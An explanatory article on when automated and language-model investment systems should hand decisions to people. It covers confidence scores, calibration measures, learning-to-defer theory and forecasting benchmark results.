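# Model confidence and agreement between models as signals for handing automated investment decisions to people

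## When should an automated investment system hand a decision to a person?

An automated investment system is software that turns prices, company accounts or news into investment decisions, with little or no human action on each one. Its owner can set it to pass some of those decisions to a person. The two obvious triggers are a low confidence score from the model and disagreement between several models on the same case. Both signals describe only the machine, but whether a handover is worth making also depends on how good the person is, what the review costs and how the price moves in the meantime.

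### The systems and their decisions

A stock ranker is a statistical model that scores many shares by expected return, so a fund can buy those at the top and perhaps bet against those at the bottom. A news classifier labels a headline or company filing as good or bad for the share price. A language-model agent is software built on a large language model, such as Claude, that collects information, picks a trade and sends the order to a broker.

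Ordinary brokerage customers can now run such agents. In a 2026 Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, the US chief executive of Moomoo, a trading platform that opened to agents in April, estimates that they could execute about 20% of its volume by the end of the year. One 19-year-old investor has an agent that scores options trades and buys when it finds a "high-confidence trade" that also meets a list of criteria. This confidence rule has only two outcomes, trade or no trade. Robinhood notifies its customers of every trade an agent makes, but a notification alone does not let anyone make the decision. Professional traders expect slower change. *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that they believe the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships will keep them in work for a while.

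The decision may be whether to make a single trade, how large to make it, or whether to run the strategy at all. When its confidence is low, a system can reduce the size of a trade without consulting a person or another model. CNA's *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That’s terrifying*, written by a hydrologist who had never traded, describes a platform that estimates probabilities with a language model, sizes its positions by the Kelly criterion and runs without supervision. The Kelly criterion is a formula for the share of capital to stake for the fastest long-run growth. For an even-money bet with a probability p of winning, the share is 2p − 1, so the stake falls from 8% of capital at p = 0.54 to 4% at p = 0.52.

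### Acting, abstaining and deferring

For each decision, the system can act by placing the order, abstain by making no trade and asking nobody, or defer (escalate) by passing the decision to a person. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026), a paper on when ranking systems should withhold a decision, also distinguishes abstaining from deferring. In its setting, abstention often means falling back on an automated default, whereas research on deferral usually models the performance of the human who takes over.

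Financial studies mostly test abstention, where the system skips a trade, rather than deferral, where it hands the decision to a person, because abstention is easier to test. A researcher can delete the low-confidence trades from a historical record and recompute the returns, but testing deferral requires knowing what a person would have chosen on each deleted trade. If a strategy's returns improve when it skips these trades, that shows the trades were bad, but not that a person would have chosen better. Abstention also affects what the fund holds, since skipping a proposed purchase leaves cash in the account, while skipping a proposed sale leaves the fund holding the share.

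A confidence score is a system's estimate, which may be inaccurate, of how likely a decision is to be right. Calibration is how closely these scores match the share of decisions that prove right. In a well-calibrated system, about 60 of every 100 trades scored 0.6 succeed. Discrimination is how well the scores rank right decisions above wrong ones, whatever their numerical values. A system that scores every trade at 0.52 and is right 52% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help anyone choose which trades to review. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, a thesis on models that abstain when confidence is low, explains why calibration alone cannot fix errors in the ranking.

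Coverage is the share of decisions that the system makes itself (for a prediction interval, it means the share of outcomes that fall inside the interval). Agreement is the degree to which several models, or several runs of one model, give the same answer. Error correlation is the tendency of models to be wrong on the same cases more often than by chance. Distribution shift is a change in the data, or in the relation between data and outcomes, after the system is fitted. A walk-forward test fits the system on past data only, evaluates it on the period that follows, and repeats this through time, which avoids some of the misleading results that distribution shift can cause. Investment results are often reported as a Sharpe ratio, the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the volatility of returns.

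### What a review has to earn

Suppose a right trade gains g and a wrong one loses l, and placing the order costs t either way. The model is right about the direction with probability p. A person looking at the same case would be right with probability q, and the review costs c. The expected values are:

- act: pg − (1 − p)l − t
- defer: qg − (1 − q)l − t − c
- abstain: 0

Subtracting the value of acting from the value of deferring gives the rule. Deferral beats acting when

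(q − p)(g + l) > c.

The left side is the person's advantage in accuracy multiplied by the difference in payoff between a right trade and a wrong one. The trading cost drops out because both routes end in a trade. Deferring must also beat abstaining, and in that comparison the trading cost matters. Acting is better than abstaining only when p exceeds (l + t)/(g + l), and deferring is better than abstaining only when q exceeds (l + t + c)/(g + l).

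If g = l = $10,000, a review costs $400 and trading costs $100, the person has to be more than two percentage points more accurate than the model for the review to be worth more than the model's own decision (400/20,000 = 0.02). For the review to be worth more than doing nothing, the person has to be right more than 52.5% of the time.

| Model's chance of being right (p) | Act | Defer to a person with q = 0.54 | Defer to a person with q = 0.52 | Abstain |
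|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −$100 | $300 | −$100 | $0 |
| 0.51 | $100 | $300 | −$100 | $0 |
| 0.52 | $300 | $300 | −$100 | $0 |
| 0.53 | $500 | $300 | −$100 | $0 |
| 0.55 | $900 | $300 | −$100 | $0 |

With the better reviewer, the system should defer whenever p is below 0.52 and act when it is above. It should never abstain, because the review is always worth $300. If the reviewer's accuracy is two percentage points lower, at 0.52, deferral never pays, so the system should act when p is above 0.505 and otherwise abstain.

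This relies heavily on q, which is a concern because nobody knows q precisely. The standard error of a success rate near one half is about 0.5 divided by the square root of the number of cases. Telling 0.54 from 0.52 at two standard errors therefore takes roughly 2,500 independent reviewed trades, or a year of work at ten reviews a day.

The system does not observe p either, so it uses its confidence score instead. The rule then works only as far as the score is calibrated. If the score is 0.55 but the true chance is 0.51, the system acts and earns an expected $100, when the better reviewer would have produced $300.

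For a review to be worth its cost, the person must be more accurate than the model by at least c/(g + l), a margin that shrinks as the stakes grow. If the trade in the example could win or lose only $1,000, the same $400 review would require a person 20 percentage points more accurate than the model, which is unrealistic in markets where 54% is a good record. If the decision is whether to keep running a strategy, with $1 million to gain or lose, a $20,000 investigation requires an advantage of only one point. Human review is therefore generally easier to justify for strategies than for individual trades, provided the person has any advantage at all in judging strategies.

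The formula assumes that the person picks a direction and trades. The calculation changes slightly if the reviewer can only approve or veto the system's proposal. Suppose the reviewer approves 60% of the trades that would succeed and 50% of those that would fail, with the same stakes and costs. At p = 0.505, the vetoes avoid $2,475 of expected losses, forgo $2,020 of expected gains and save $45 in trading costs, for a benefit of $500 against a review cost of $400. At p = 0.52, the benefit falls to about $365 and the review loses money. Vetoes help less as the model improves because more of the rejected trades would have succeeded.

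### Why low confidence is not enough

None of the conditions above has the form "defer when p is low". Consider two proposed trades with the stakes and costs of the example. On the first, the model has a 0.50 chance of being right and the person 0.51, so the best choice is to abstain. On the second, the model's chance is 0.53 and the person's is 0.58, perhaps because the person follows that company closely. Deferring on the second trade is worth $1,100 and acting is worth $500, so the system should defer, even though its confidence is higher than on the first. Low confidence is a reason to defer only if the person's advantage on that case is worth more than the review costs, and a case that is hard for a model may be just as hard for a portfolio manager.

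Early theory about when a system should decline to decide did not model the person who would decide instead. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) gave the optimal rule for a pattern-recognition system that can reject a case instead of classifying it, and described the tradeoff between the system's error rate and its rejection rate. Chow had derived the optimal rule for a fixed rejection cost in 1957, according to *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019). If an error has a cost of 1, a correct answer 0 and a rejection r, Chow's rule, as *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) formally states it, is to reject a case when the probability of its most likely class is at most 1 − r.

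The rule reproduces the figures in the table. A right trade nets $9,900 and a wrong one loses $10,100, a spread of $20,000. Abstaining yields $9,900 less than a right trade, which is 0.495 of the spread, so the cut-off for acting is 1 − 0.495 = 0.505. Deferring to the better reviewer is worth $300, which is $9,600 less than a right trade, or 0.48 of the spread, so the cut-off is 0.52. Deferring to the weaker reviewer is worth $10,000 less than a right trade, exactly half the spread, so the cut-off is 0.50. A model that picks the likelier of two directions always has at least a 0.50 probability of being right, so under the rule, deferring to the weaker reviewer is never better than acting.

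A firm that cannot put a price on a rejection can instead cap the error rate of the decisions it automates, or fix the share it automates because its staff can review only so many. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, prove that both approaches lead to the same kind of strategy as pricing rejections, which is to keep cases whose expected loss is below a threshold, reject those above it, and randomise at the boundary if necessary. If the share of rejections is fixed, the score only has to rank the cases correctly. That result concerns abstention, though. A firm with a fixed number of reviews a day should rank cases by what the person would add, (q − p)(g + l), and this ranking can differ a good deal from one based on the model's confidence.

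Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, introduced the term "learning to defer" for systems that take the second decision-maker into account. The model either predicts or passes the case to a person, who may have information the model lacks but may also be biased or inconsistent. They prove that Chow's type of problem is the special case in which the person's expected loss is the same on every case, as in the table above, where q is fixed. In their medical example, a model is poor at detecting a non-pigmented form of melanoma, and a confidence rule would pass those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at them, the model should predict despite its uncertainty.

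*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives the corresponding rule for individual cases. The system defers when the model's highest class probability is no greater than the probability that the expert is right on that case. The paper also allows an extra charge for consulting the expert, which makes the rule match the one derived here. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) extends the rule to several experts, comparing the model only with the expert most likely to be right.

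Mozannar and Sontag also show that comparing two confidence estimates can fail if the model was trained without regard to the expert. In their example, the cases fall into two groups, and the expert is perfect on the larger one. A model too simple to fit both groups fits neither when it is trained on all the cases. If the same model is trained together with the deferral rule, it can fit the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert. An investment firm could face the same problem if its ranker uses its limited capacity on companies that its analysts already judge well. The mathematical result is more likely to carry over to markets than the size of the gains, because Mozannar and Sontag ran their experiments on images, offensive language and chest X-rays, where expert accuracy is far above chance and labels are comparatively clean.

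The most recent work keeps the rule and examines how a system can learn to apply it while operating. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026), which deals with numerical forecasts, finds an expert consultation worthwhile when the expected reduction in loss exceeds the fee. It also covers a situation familiar in trading, where the outcome is always visible but the expert's answer is available only if the system has paid for it. A fund can check afterwards whether its model was right about any share it scored, so it gathers evidence about p from every case but about q only from the cases it sent to a person.

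There is little evidence from finance to test this theory against. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (Inácio, Cerqueira and colleagues, 2026) calls even plain abstention underexplored in forecasting. *Uncertainty Quantification for Financial Foundation Models* (Zhao, Sun and Xu, 2026) surveyed work on uncertainty in finance and found 24 studies with substantial quantitative results. Of the 26 pairings of method and task it coded, five concerned financial decisions. It argues that a study of decisions should show that the uncertainty estimate changes the chosen action and improves it, which is a stricter test than showing that the estimate predicts errors.

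### The cost of delay

A review takes time, and in a market the value of a decision can change while it waits. If a buy signal is correct, other traders may find the same information and push the price up before the person replies. Let d be the average amount by which the price moves against the trade during the review. A right trade then gains g − d and a wrong one loses l + d, so the expected value of deferring falls by exactly d, and the rule becomes

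(q − p)(g + l) > c + d.

In the worked example, with the better reviewer, a delay that costs $100 lowers the cut-off for deferral from 0.52 to 0.515. A delay that costs $300 leaves the review with no net value. On a $500,000 position, a price move of 0.06% causes a $300 loss.

How much a delay for human review matters depends on how long the signal lasts. Observer's *The Personality Problem at the Heart of A.I. Trading* (2026) puts the window between signal and action in liquid markets such as crypto at milliseconds and calls autonomous execution a structural imperative. It is an opinion piece and offers no measurements, but if the window is anywhere near that short, people can't review individual trades and have to review the strategy or its limits instead. If a ranking model rebalances a portfolio only once a month, the portfolio will usually lose little money while a person spends an hour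 reviewing a decision, unless the news is about that same hour.

In experiments with explicit fees, automated systems defer less often as the fee for consulting an expert rises. *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (2026) varied the fee from 0 to 6.40 on a forecasting dataset called Jena, keeping the data and the pool of experts fixed. At a fee of 0.80, the method consulted an expert on 60.6% of rounds and had a combined cost of 3.078, compared with 3.290 for the best competing method. At 6.40, it consulted nobody and had a cost of 4.183, while always deferring had a cost of 8.898. The experiment is not specific to human reviewers or investments, but it shows how much a fixed rule of always deferring can add to the total cost when the fee is high.

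Checking agreement by running the same model repeatedly also adds latency and cost, as Zhao and colleagues point out. The system incurs both on every case it checks, including those it then decides itself. If fifty low-confidence decisions join the review queue at once on a turbulent morning, the last waits for the other forty-nine, probably while prices are moving faster than usual. An average d from quiet months will therefore be too low. If the person doesn't answer in time, the system has to act or abstain by default. For a sale under review, it will already have held the position while waiting.

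## Where does a confidence score come from, and how is its calibration tested?

How closely a confidence score tracks p, the model's true chance of being right, depends a good deal on how the system produces it.

### How systems produce a score

A classifier that sorts shares into "up" and "down" computes a raw number, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing each result by their total. The usual confidence score is the largest of these probabilities. Because the probabilities always sum to one, the classifier can give a high score even to a company unlike any in its training data.

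A language model computes probabilities for the next token, which is a word or part of a word. If the prompt asks for UP or DOWN, a developer can compare the probabilities of those two tokens. Singh and Rezaeimanesh (2026), in *Ordinal Gates, Cardinal Bets*, did this for news headlines about Nasdaq-100 companies, using two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The two tokens' logits, the raw scores from which probabilities are computed, often differed by more than 20. This pushed typical confidence to 0.97 or 0.98, but the forecasts of the next session's direction were right only 50.3% to 51.8% of the time. A token probability measures how likely the model is to write a particular word, which can be nearly certain even when the direction of the share price is not. They also tested P(True) on Qwen, a method in which the developer asks the model whether its own answer is true and uses the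 probability of "True" as the confidence score. Both methods need access to the model's token probabilities.

Asking the model to state its confidence works without that access. The statement can be a number from 0 to 100 or a phrase such as "fairly likely", which somebody has to convert into a number before testing it. The model generates the statement as text, so it need not match the token probabilities or how often the model has been right. Some outputs are also unusable, and in Singh and Rezaeimanesh's test between 2.6% and 3.5% had no readable direction and confidence.

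A system can also ask one model the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and use the share of matching answers as the score. For free-text answers, a method called semantic entropy groups answers with the same meaning before measuring how much they vary. When Singh and Rezaeimanesh sampled five answers for each company and day, all five agreed in 96% to 98% of cases, so the score was almost always at its maximum even though the models were right only about half the time. Repeated sampling measures how stable an answer is, so a mistake that the model makes consistently also gets a high score.

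Another option is to train a second model to predict the first one's errors. It learns from past decisions with known outcomes, using inputs such as the share's volatility, the age of the news or the first model's internal activations. This comes closest to estimating p directly. However, it needs many past decisions from a period the first model was not trained on, because errors on training data are unusually small. It also can't learn about kinds of error that have not happened yet. In markets, where much of the error is noise, it may learn little more than that volatile shares are hard to forecast. Zhao and colleagues list financial examples in stock ranking and question answering, and warn that neither learned scores nor token probabilities are necessarily calibrated.

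### Conformal prediction intervals

Some systems forecast the size of a return and attach an interval to the forecast. Conformal prediction builds the interval from the model's past errors. Suppose a model has made 99 return forecasts on data it was not fitted to. The developer sorts the absolute errors from smallest to largest and finds that the 80th is two percentage points. The 80% interval for the next forecast is the forecast plus or minus two percentage points.

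The guarantee assumes that the next error is equally likely to take any rank when sorted with the 99 old errors. It then has an 80% chance of being among the smallest 80 of the 100, which puts the outcome inside the interval. This holds even for a bad model, though its intervals are wider. But past and future errors must be interchangeable, and a change in the market can break that condition.

The guarantee covers only the average, so an interval that contains 80% of outcomes overall might contain 85% on ordinary days and 40% on days when companies report earnings. The basic method also gives every forecast an interval of the same width, so the width can't help decide which cases to hand to a person. Developers can scale the errors by each share's recent volatility, but then the most volatile shares get the widest intervals, and those aren't necessarily the shares whose direction the model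 is most likely to get wrong.

A very wide interval almost always contains the outcome, so a test should also consider width. *FinBench* (Ghosh and Devarakonda, 2026), a benchmark for financial forecasts, uses the Winkler score, for which lower is better. For an 80% interval, the score is the interval's width, plus ten times the distance from the outcome to the nearest end of the interval if the outcome falls outside it. If the return is −2.5%, an interval from −2% to +2% scores 4 + 10 × 0.5 = 9, and one from −3% to +3% scores 6. If the return is zero, the narrower interval scores 4 and the wider one still scores 6.

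### What one score leaves out

Consider a system that reads an earnings release, interprets the company's revised guidance, forecasts the market's response and recommends buying the share. Its answer might come with a score of 0.9, but that number does not identify which step might be wrong. Zhao and colleagues distinguish six sources of uncertainty in such a workflow:

| Source | Question in the earnings example |
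|---|---|
| Evidence and grounding | Is this the correct release, and was it public at the time of the decision? |
| Distribution shift | Does the system's past reliability still apply in this market? |
| Knowledge and capability | Can the system handle this kind of accounting and arithmetic? |
| Reasoning and interpretation | Does "guidance has improved" follow from the reported figures? |
| Financial outcome | What range of price moves is plausible? |
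| Decision under constraints | Is buying the best action, given costs, liquidity and risk limits? |

A system's 0.9 confidence that a company's guidance has improved can be justified and still be little help in predicting whether the share price will rise, because investors may already have expected the improvement. Even a sound forecast of a rise isn't enough reason to buy, since the fund may already hold as much of that company as its limits allow.

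The distinction matters for deferral because a person can reduce some of these uncertainties much more easily than others. An analyst can check the date of a filing or redo a calculation in minutes, and a portfolio manager may know about a constraint that the system doesn't know about. Nobody can remove the uncertainty that comes from future news. If low confidence mostly reflects that uncertainty, the reviewer's q will probably be as close to one half as the model's p. Zhao and colleagues found that none of the 24 empirical studies in their survey carried the reliability of evidence or reasoning through the forecast to a constrained financial action.

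### Calibration measures on twenty trades

Suppose a system has placed 20 trades, with three different confidence scores:

| Score | Trades | Right | Share right | Score minus share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 10 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.70 | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.90 | 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

A reliability diagram plots the confidence score on the horizontal axis against the share of predictions that were right on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated system's points would lie on the diagonal. Here all three points lie 0.10 below it, so the system is overconfident.

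Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of cases in each group. For these trades it is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.10. When scores take many values, the analyst first sorts them into bins, often ten of equal width, and the choice of bins somewhat affects the ECE.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome, which is 1 for a right trade and 0 for a wrong one. A trade scored 0.90 adds 0.01 to the sum of squared differences if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. The sum for all 20 trades is 4.70, so the Brier score is 0.235. A lower Brier score is better, and a confidence score of 0.50 on every trade would produce 0.25.

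The Brier score splits into reliability − resolution + uncertainty. The split is exact when all the cases in a group have the same confidence score.

- Reliability is the average squared gap between the score and the share right. It is 0.10² = 0.010, and despite the name, lower is better.
- Resolution is the average squared distance between each group's share right and the overall share right, which is 0.60. It is 0.5 × 0.10² + 0.25 × 0² + 0.25 × 0.20² = 0.015, and higher is better.
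- Uncertainty is the overall share right multiplied by the share wrong, 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.240. It does not depend on the scores.

Together they give 0.010 − 0.015 + 0.240 = 0.235, as before. The table compares these scores with two alternatives for the same trades:

| Scores | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.70 and 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.235 |
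| Each lowered by 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.015 | 0.225 |
| 0.60 on every trade | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.240 |

The constant score is perfectly calibrated but has the worst Brier score of the three. The earlier model that scores every trade at 0.52 and is right 52% of the time also has an ECE and a resolution of zero, so its Brier score is 0.52 × 0.48 = 0.2496. Its scores can't rank trades for review, whereas the overconfident system's scores separate trades that succeed half the time from trades that succeed 80% of the time.

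Resolution also limits how much accuracy can be gained by selecting cases by score. Singh and Rezaeimanesh prove that when a system keeps the top-scored fraction k of its cases, accuracy on those cases can exceed the average by at most √(resolution × (1 − k)/k). For the top-scored quarter of the 20 trades, the limit is √(0.015 × 3), or about 0.21, and the actual gain is 0.20. The same argument limits how far accuracy on the lowest-scored fraction can fall below the average.

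In the stock-news data, resolution was only 0.07% to 0.4% of uncertainty, which was about 0.249. Even at 0.4%, the 10% of cases with the lowest confidence scores can be at most about nine percentage points less accurate than average, so removing them can raise average accuracy by at most about one point.

Small samples make calibration look worse than it is. With 100 trades in a bin and a success rate near one half, the standard error is five percentage points, and chance alone produces an average gap of about four points between confidence and the observed success rate. A perfectly calibrated system with 1,000 such trades in ten equal bins would therefore have a measured ECE of around 0.04.

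### Recalibration and the ranking of cases

Temperature scaling is a common way to correct overconfidence. The developer divides every logit by the same number, the temperature T, before applying softmax, and chooses T so that the probabilities best fit the outcomes on held-out data. With two classes whose logits differ by D, the confidence becomes 1/(1 + e^(−D/T)). A temperature above 1 moves the confidence towards 0.50. If D is 4 on one trade and 3 on another, the scores are 0.98 and 0.95 at T = 1, and 0.60 and 0.57 at T = 10.

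Singh and Rezaeimanesh fitted a temperature for each model on 2021 data and tested the models on data from 2022 and 2023. The ECE of the token-based scores fell from about 0.47 to between 0.03 and 0.04, and the ranking of the cases did not change.

A strictly increasing recalibration does not change which cases make up the lowest-scoring 10%, provided the system breaks ties in the same way. If case A scores lower than case B before recalibration, it also scores lower afterwards, and equal scores remain equal. Every case therefore has exactly as many cases below it as before. If a firm's staff can review only one decision in ten, and the firm sends them the lowest-scoring ones, they will receive the same decisions before and after recalibration.

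With a fixed cut-off, recalibration can change which trades are deferred. Suppose the system defers every trade with a score below 0.70. With the original scores in the 20-trade example, it defers the ten trades at 0.60. After every score is lowered by 0.10, it defers 15, because the trades that had 0.70 now have 0.60. In general, a cut-off of 0.70 on the new scores is equivalent to a cut-off on the old scores at the value that f maps to 0.70. A firm that sets its cut-off from costs, like the 0.52 in the earlier example, therefore needs calibrated scores. If a firm chose its cut-off by trial and error, recalibrating the scores without changing the cut-off can greatly increase or reduce the number of reviews.

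There are two technical exceptions. Isotonic regression, a recalibration method that fits a step function to the data, never reverses the order of two cases but can give them the same score. Singh and Rezaeimanesh broke such ties with the original scores, which preserved the selection exactly. Temperature scaling can also reorder cases when there are three or more classes. For example, a system choosing between buy, hold and sell might have a top logit that is 1 above the second and 13 above the third for one share, and 1.8 above both for another. At a temperature of 1, the top probabilities are 0.73 for the first share and 0.75 for the second. At a temperature of 3, they are 0.58 and 0.48, so the order has reversed.

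In tests on image and language data, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) found in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that simple recalibration rarely changes the ranking of cases by confidence much. Methods that also use information about the case improved the ranking. In an investment system, for example, a score of 0.70 might mean 55% accuracy for biotechnology companies, while 0.65 means 60% for utilities. Correcting each sector separately would move the biotechnology trades ahead of the utility trades in the queue for review. But it takes many trades to tell 55% from 60%, so there may not be enough data to estimate such differences.

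### How well calibrated are language models?

Prediction markets provide a convenient test because their questions have dated, unambiguous answers. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, introduced KalshiBench, a set of questions from Kalshi, a regulated US exchange for bets on events. He tested five models on 300 questions that closed after 1 October 2025, the latest training cutoff among the models. Each model received the question, the rules for settling it and an instruction to be calibrated. It had to answer yes or no and give its confidence, from 0 to 100, that the answer was yes.

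Nel reports ECEs from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning, and concludes that reasoning makes calibration worse. The size of the error for GPT-5.2 is doubtful. It answered "no" 231 times but gave a number below 50 only once. It was probably stating its confidence in its own answer, and the ECE calculation treated a confident "no" as a confident "yes". DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen show a milder version of the same mismatch:

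| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Difference (points) | Reported ECE | "No" answers | Scores below 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 73.8% | 4.5 | 0.120 | 191 | 177 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 73.7% | 9.4 | 0.284 | 204 | 42 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 79.4% | 12.3 | 0.298 | 211 | 70 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.3% | 80.1% | 14.8 | 0.395 | 231 | 1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 81.7% | 16.0 | 0.297 | 228 | 117 |

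The average confidence in the table counts a score of 30 as 70% confidence in "no", so it doesn't depend on how a model interpreted the instruction. On this measure, four of the models are still clearly overconfident, but GPT-5.2 is no longer the worst. The evidence that Claude is overconfident is weaker, because its difference of 4.5 points is less than two standard errors, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster with the same scores would have a measured ECE of about 0.06 on so few questions. The misreading also affects the Brier scores, so Nel's finding that only Claude beat a constant forecast of the base rate is unreliable for the other models. Even when their confidence was above 90%, the five models were wrong on 15% to 32% of answers.

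These models differed much less in accuracy than in overconfidence. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) reports a similar result for four agents that forecast football matches. Their predictions were much alike and did not beat the betting market, but their calibration differed sharply.

KalshiBench contains only eight financial questions and four economic ones. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) used 334 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, including more than 80 on economics and finance, such as whether inflation would be within a given range. Lu gave 12 models summaries of recent news and collected five forecasts from each model per question. The best model, OpenAI's o3, had a Brier score of 0.135. Eleven of the 12 scored worse on economics and finance than on politics, although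 Brier scores also depend on how evenly the outcomes in each category are split. The models were typically overconfident about events they considered likely. GPT-4.1 was well calibrated for forecasts up to about 70% but overconfident above that.

Lu concludes that experts remain far ahead, but this compares the experts' median score over questions (0.0225) with o3's mean (0.135). The experts' mean was 0.157, on 157 of the 334 questions. On a separate set of 130 questions, the experts' mean was 0.122 on the 41 they answered, and o3's was 0.138 on all 130. Without scores on the same questions, neither comparison of means shows who forecasts better. For deferral decisions, the headline figures would suggest a much larger advantage for the person, q − p, than the evidence supports.

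*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) is a larger test that includes models released in 2026. It tested six models on 3,000 resolved questions from Polymarket, another prediction market, giving them only the question, without news or prices. On questions that resolved from 30 June 2025 onwards, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a Brier score of 0.192, better than the 0.216 for a constant forecast equal to the share of "yes" outcomes. The older Opus 4.1 did slightly better, at 0.183. Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.189, but about 480 of its 1,152 questions had resolved before its training data ended, so that data may have included some of the outcomes.

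Li and colleagues split the Opus score into a reliability of 0.012, a resolution of 0.034 and an uncertainty of 0.215. Perfect calibration would therefore improve the score by only 0.012. The KalshiBench bins for Opus 4.5 give similar values, with a reliability of about 0.020 and a resolution of 0.034.

Only 14 of the later Polymarket questions concerned finance, so these results are weak evidence about calibration on trades. *FinBench* would test this directly by having models forecast the probability that a share will rise by a set time that day and give an 80% interval for its return, using only information available at the time of the forecast. So far, Ghosh and Devarakonda have published a pilot with 33 forecasts for three shares on a single day, which is too few to estimate calibration.

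The resolution figures suggest that results on event questions will not carry over to share prices. For Opus 4.6 on Polymarket, resolution was about 16% of uncertainty, at least 40 times the proportion Singh and Rezaeimanesh found for stock news. Their models were smaller and older, which may explain part of the difference. But an informed reader can partly work out the answers to many event questions, while a share price already reflects much of what informed readers know.

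## Does confidence separate good investment decisions from bad ones?

In the most thorough test on shares so far, language models' confidence scores separated right calls from wrong ones so weakly that skipping low-confidence trades brought no reliable gain. Tests on faster markets had better results, but mostly in accuracy rather than profit. None of these experiments gave the skipped trades to a person, so they provide evidence about the model's chance of being right (p) but not the person's (q).

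### Measuring the separation

A risk-coverage curve shows how the error rate changes as a system keeps fewer decisions. The system drops the lowest-scored cases first, and the curve plots the error rate among the remaining ones (the risk) against coverage. The 20 trades from the calibration example give three points on the curve:

| Trades kept | Coverage | Error rate among kept trades | Error rate among dropped trades |
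|---|---|---|---|
| The 5 scored 0.90 | 25% | 20% | 47% |
| The 10 scored 0.70 or more | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| All 20 | 100% | 40% | – |

If the score were uninformative, the curve would be flat at 40%. The last column describes the cases a person would receive under deferral. If the system defers the ten lowest-scored trades, the person gets trades on which the model does no better than chance.

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) averages the error rate over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. *Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026), a paper on abstention in image tasks, uses it to summarise performance in one number. For the 20 trades, the AURC is about 0.30 if the system breaks ties at random, against 0.40 for a random order. Even a perfect order would give about 0.09, because the eight wrong trades must be included as coverage approaches 100%. The AURC therefore depends on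 the system's overall error rate, so it is a poor way to compare confidence scores from systems of different accuracy. Inácio and colleagues also measure the distance to an "oracle" curve, which ranks the cases by their actual errors.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen right decision has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. *SteerConf* (2025), a paper on getting language models to state their confidence, uses AUROC to measure how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones. Pairing every right trade with every wrong one among the 20 trades gives 96 pairs. The right trade has the higher score in 43 pairs and the same score in 35, so the AUROC is (43 + 17.5)/96, or 0.63.

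Two scores can have nearly the same AUROC but very different calibration. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compares a language model's stated confidence on forecasting questions with a score that a small second model computes from its internal activations. The AUROCs were 0.758 and 0.756, but the expected calibration error was 0.093 for the stated confidence and 0.044 for the computed score. When the model stated a confidence of 0.93, it was right 70% of the time. A firm that sends a fixed share of decisions to people would separate good decisions from bad ones about equally well with either score.

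### A ceiling on the gain from selection

Resolution, the part of the Brier score that measures how much success rates differ between confidence scores, limits the whole risk-coverage curve. Keeping only a share φ of cases raises accuracy by Cov(r, k)/φ, where r is the success rate at each case's score and k is 1 if the system keeps the case and 0 if it does not.

A covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). The standard deviation of the success rate is √resolution, and that of the keep-or-drop variable is √(φ(1 − φ)). Dividing their product by φ gives the limit that Singh and Rezaeimanesh prove, already applied to the 20 trades:

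gain in accuracy ≤ √(resolution × (1 − φ)/φ).

In the stock-news data, resolution was at best 0.4% of uncertainty, or roughly 0.001, and its square root is about 0.032. If the system keeps 10% of cases (φ = 0.1), then (1 − φ)/φ is 9. The ceiling is therefore √9 × 0.032, or about 9.5 percentage points.

| Share kept | Ceiling at the highest resolution (0.4%) | Ceiling at the lowest resolution (0.07%) | Gain at 0.4% if accuracy rises evenly with rank |
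|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.5 points | 4.0 points | 4.9 points |
| 25% | 5.5 points | 2.3 points | 4.1 points |
| 50% | 3.2 points | 1.3 points | 2.7 points |
| 90% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |

The ceilings are generous, because a score reaches the 9.5 points only if all cases in its top tenth have the same success rate and all other cases share a lower one. Such a score can't also reach the ceiling at 50%. The last column instead assumes that the success rate rises linearly from the lowest-ranked case to the highest. The same resolution then adds about five points in the top tenth and gives an AUROC of about 0.54.

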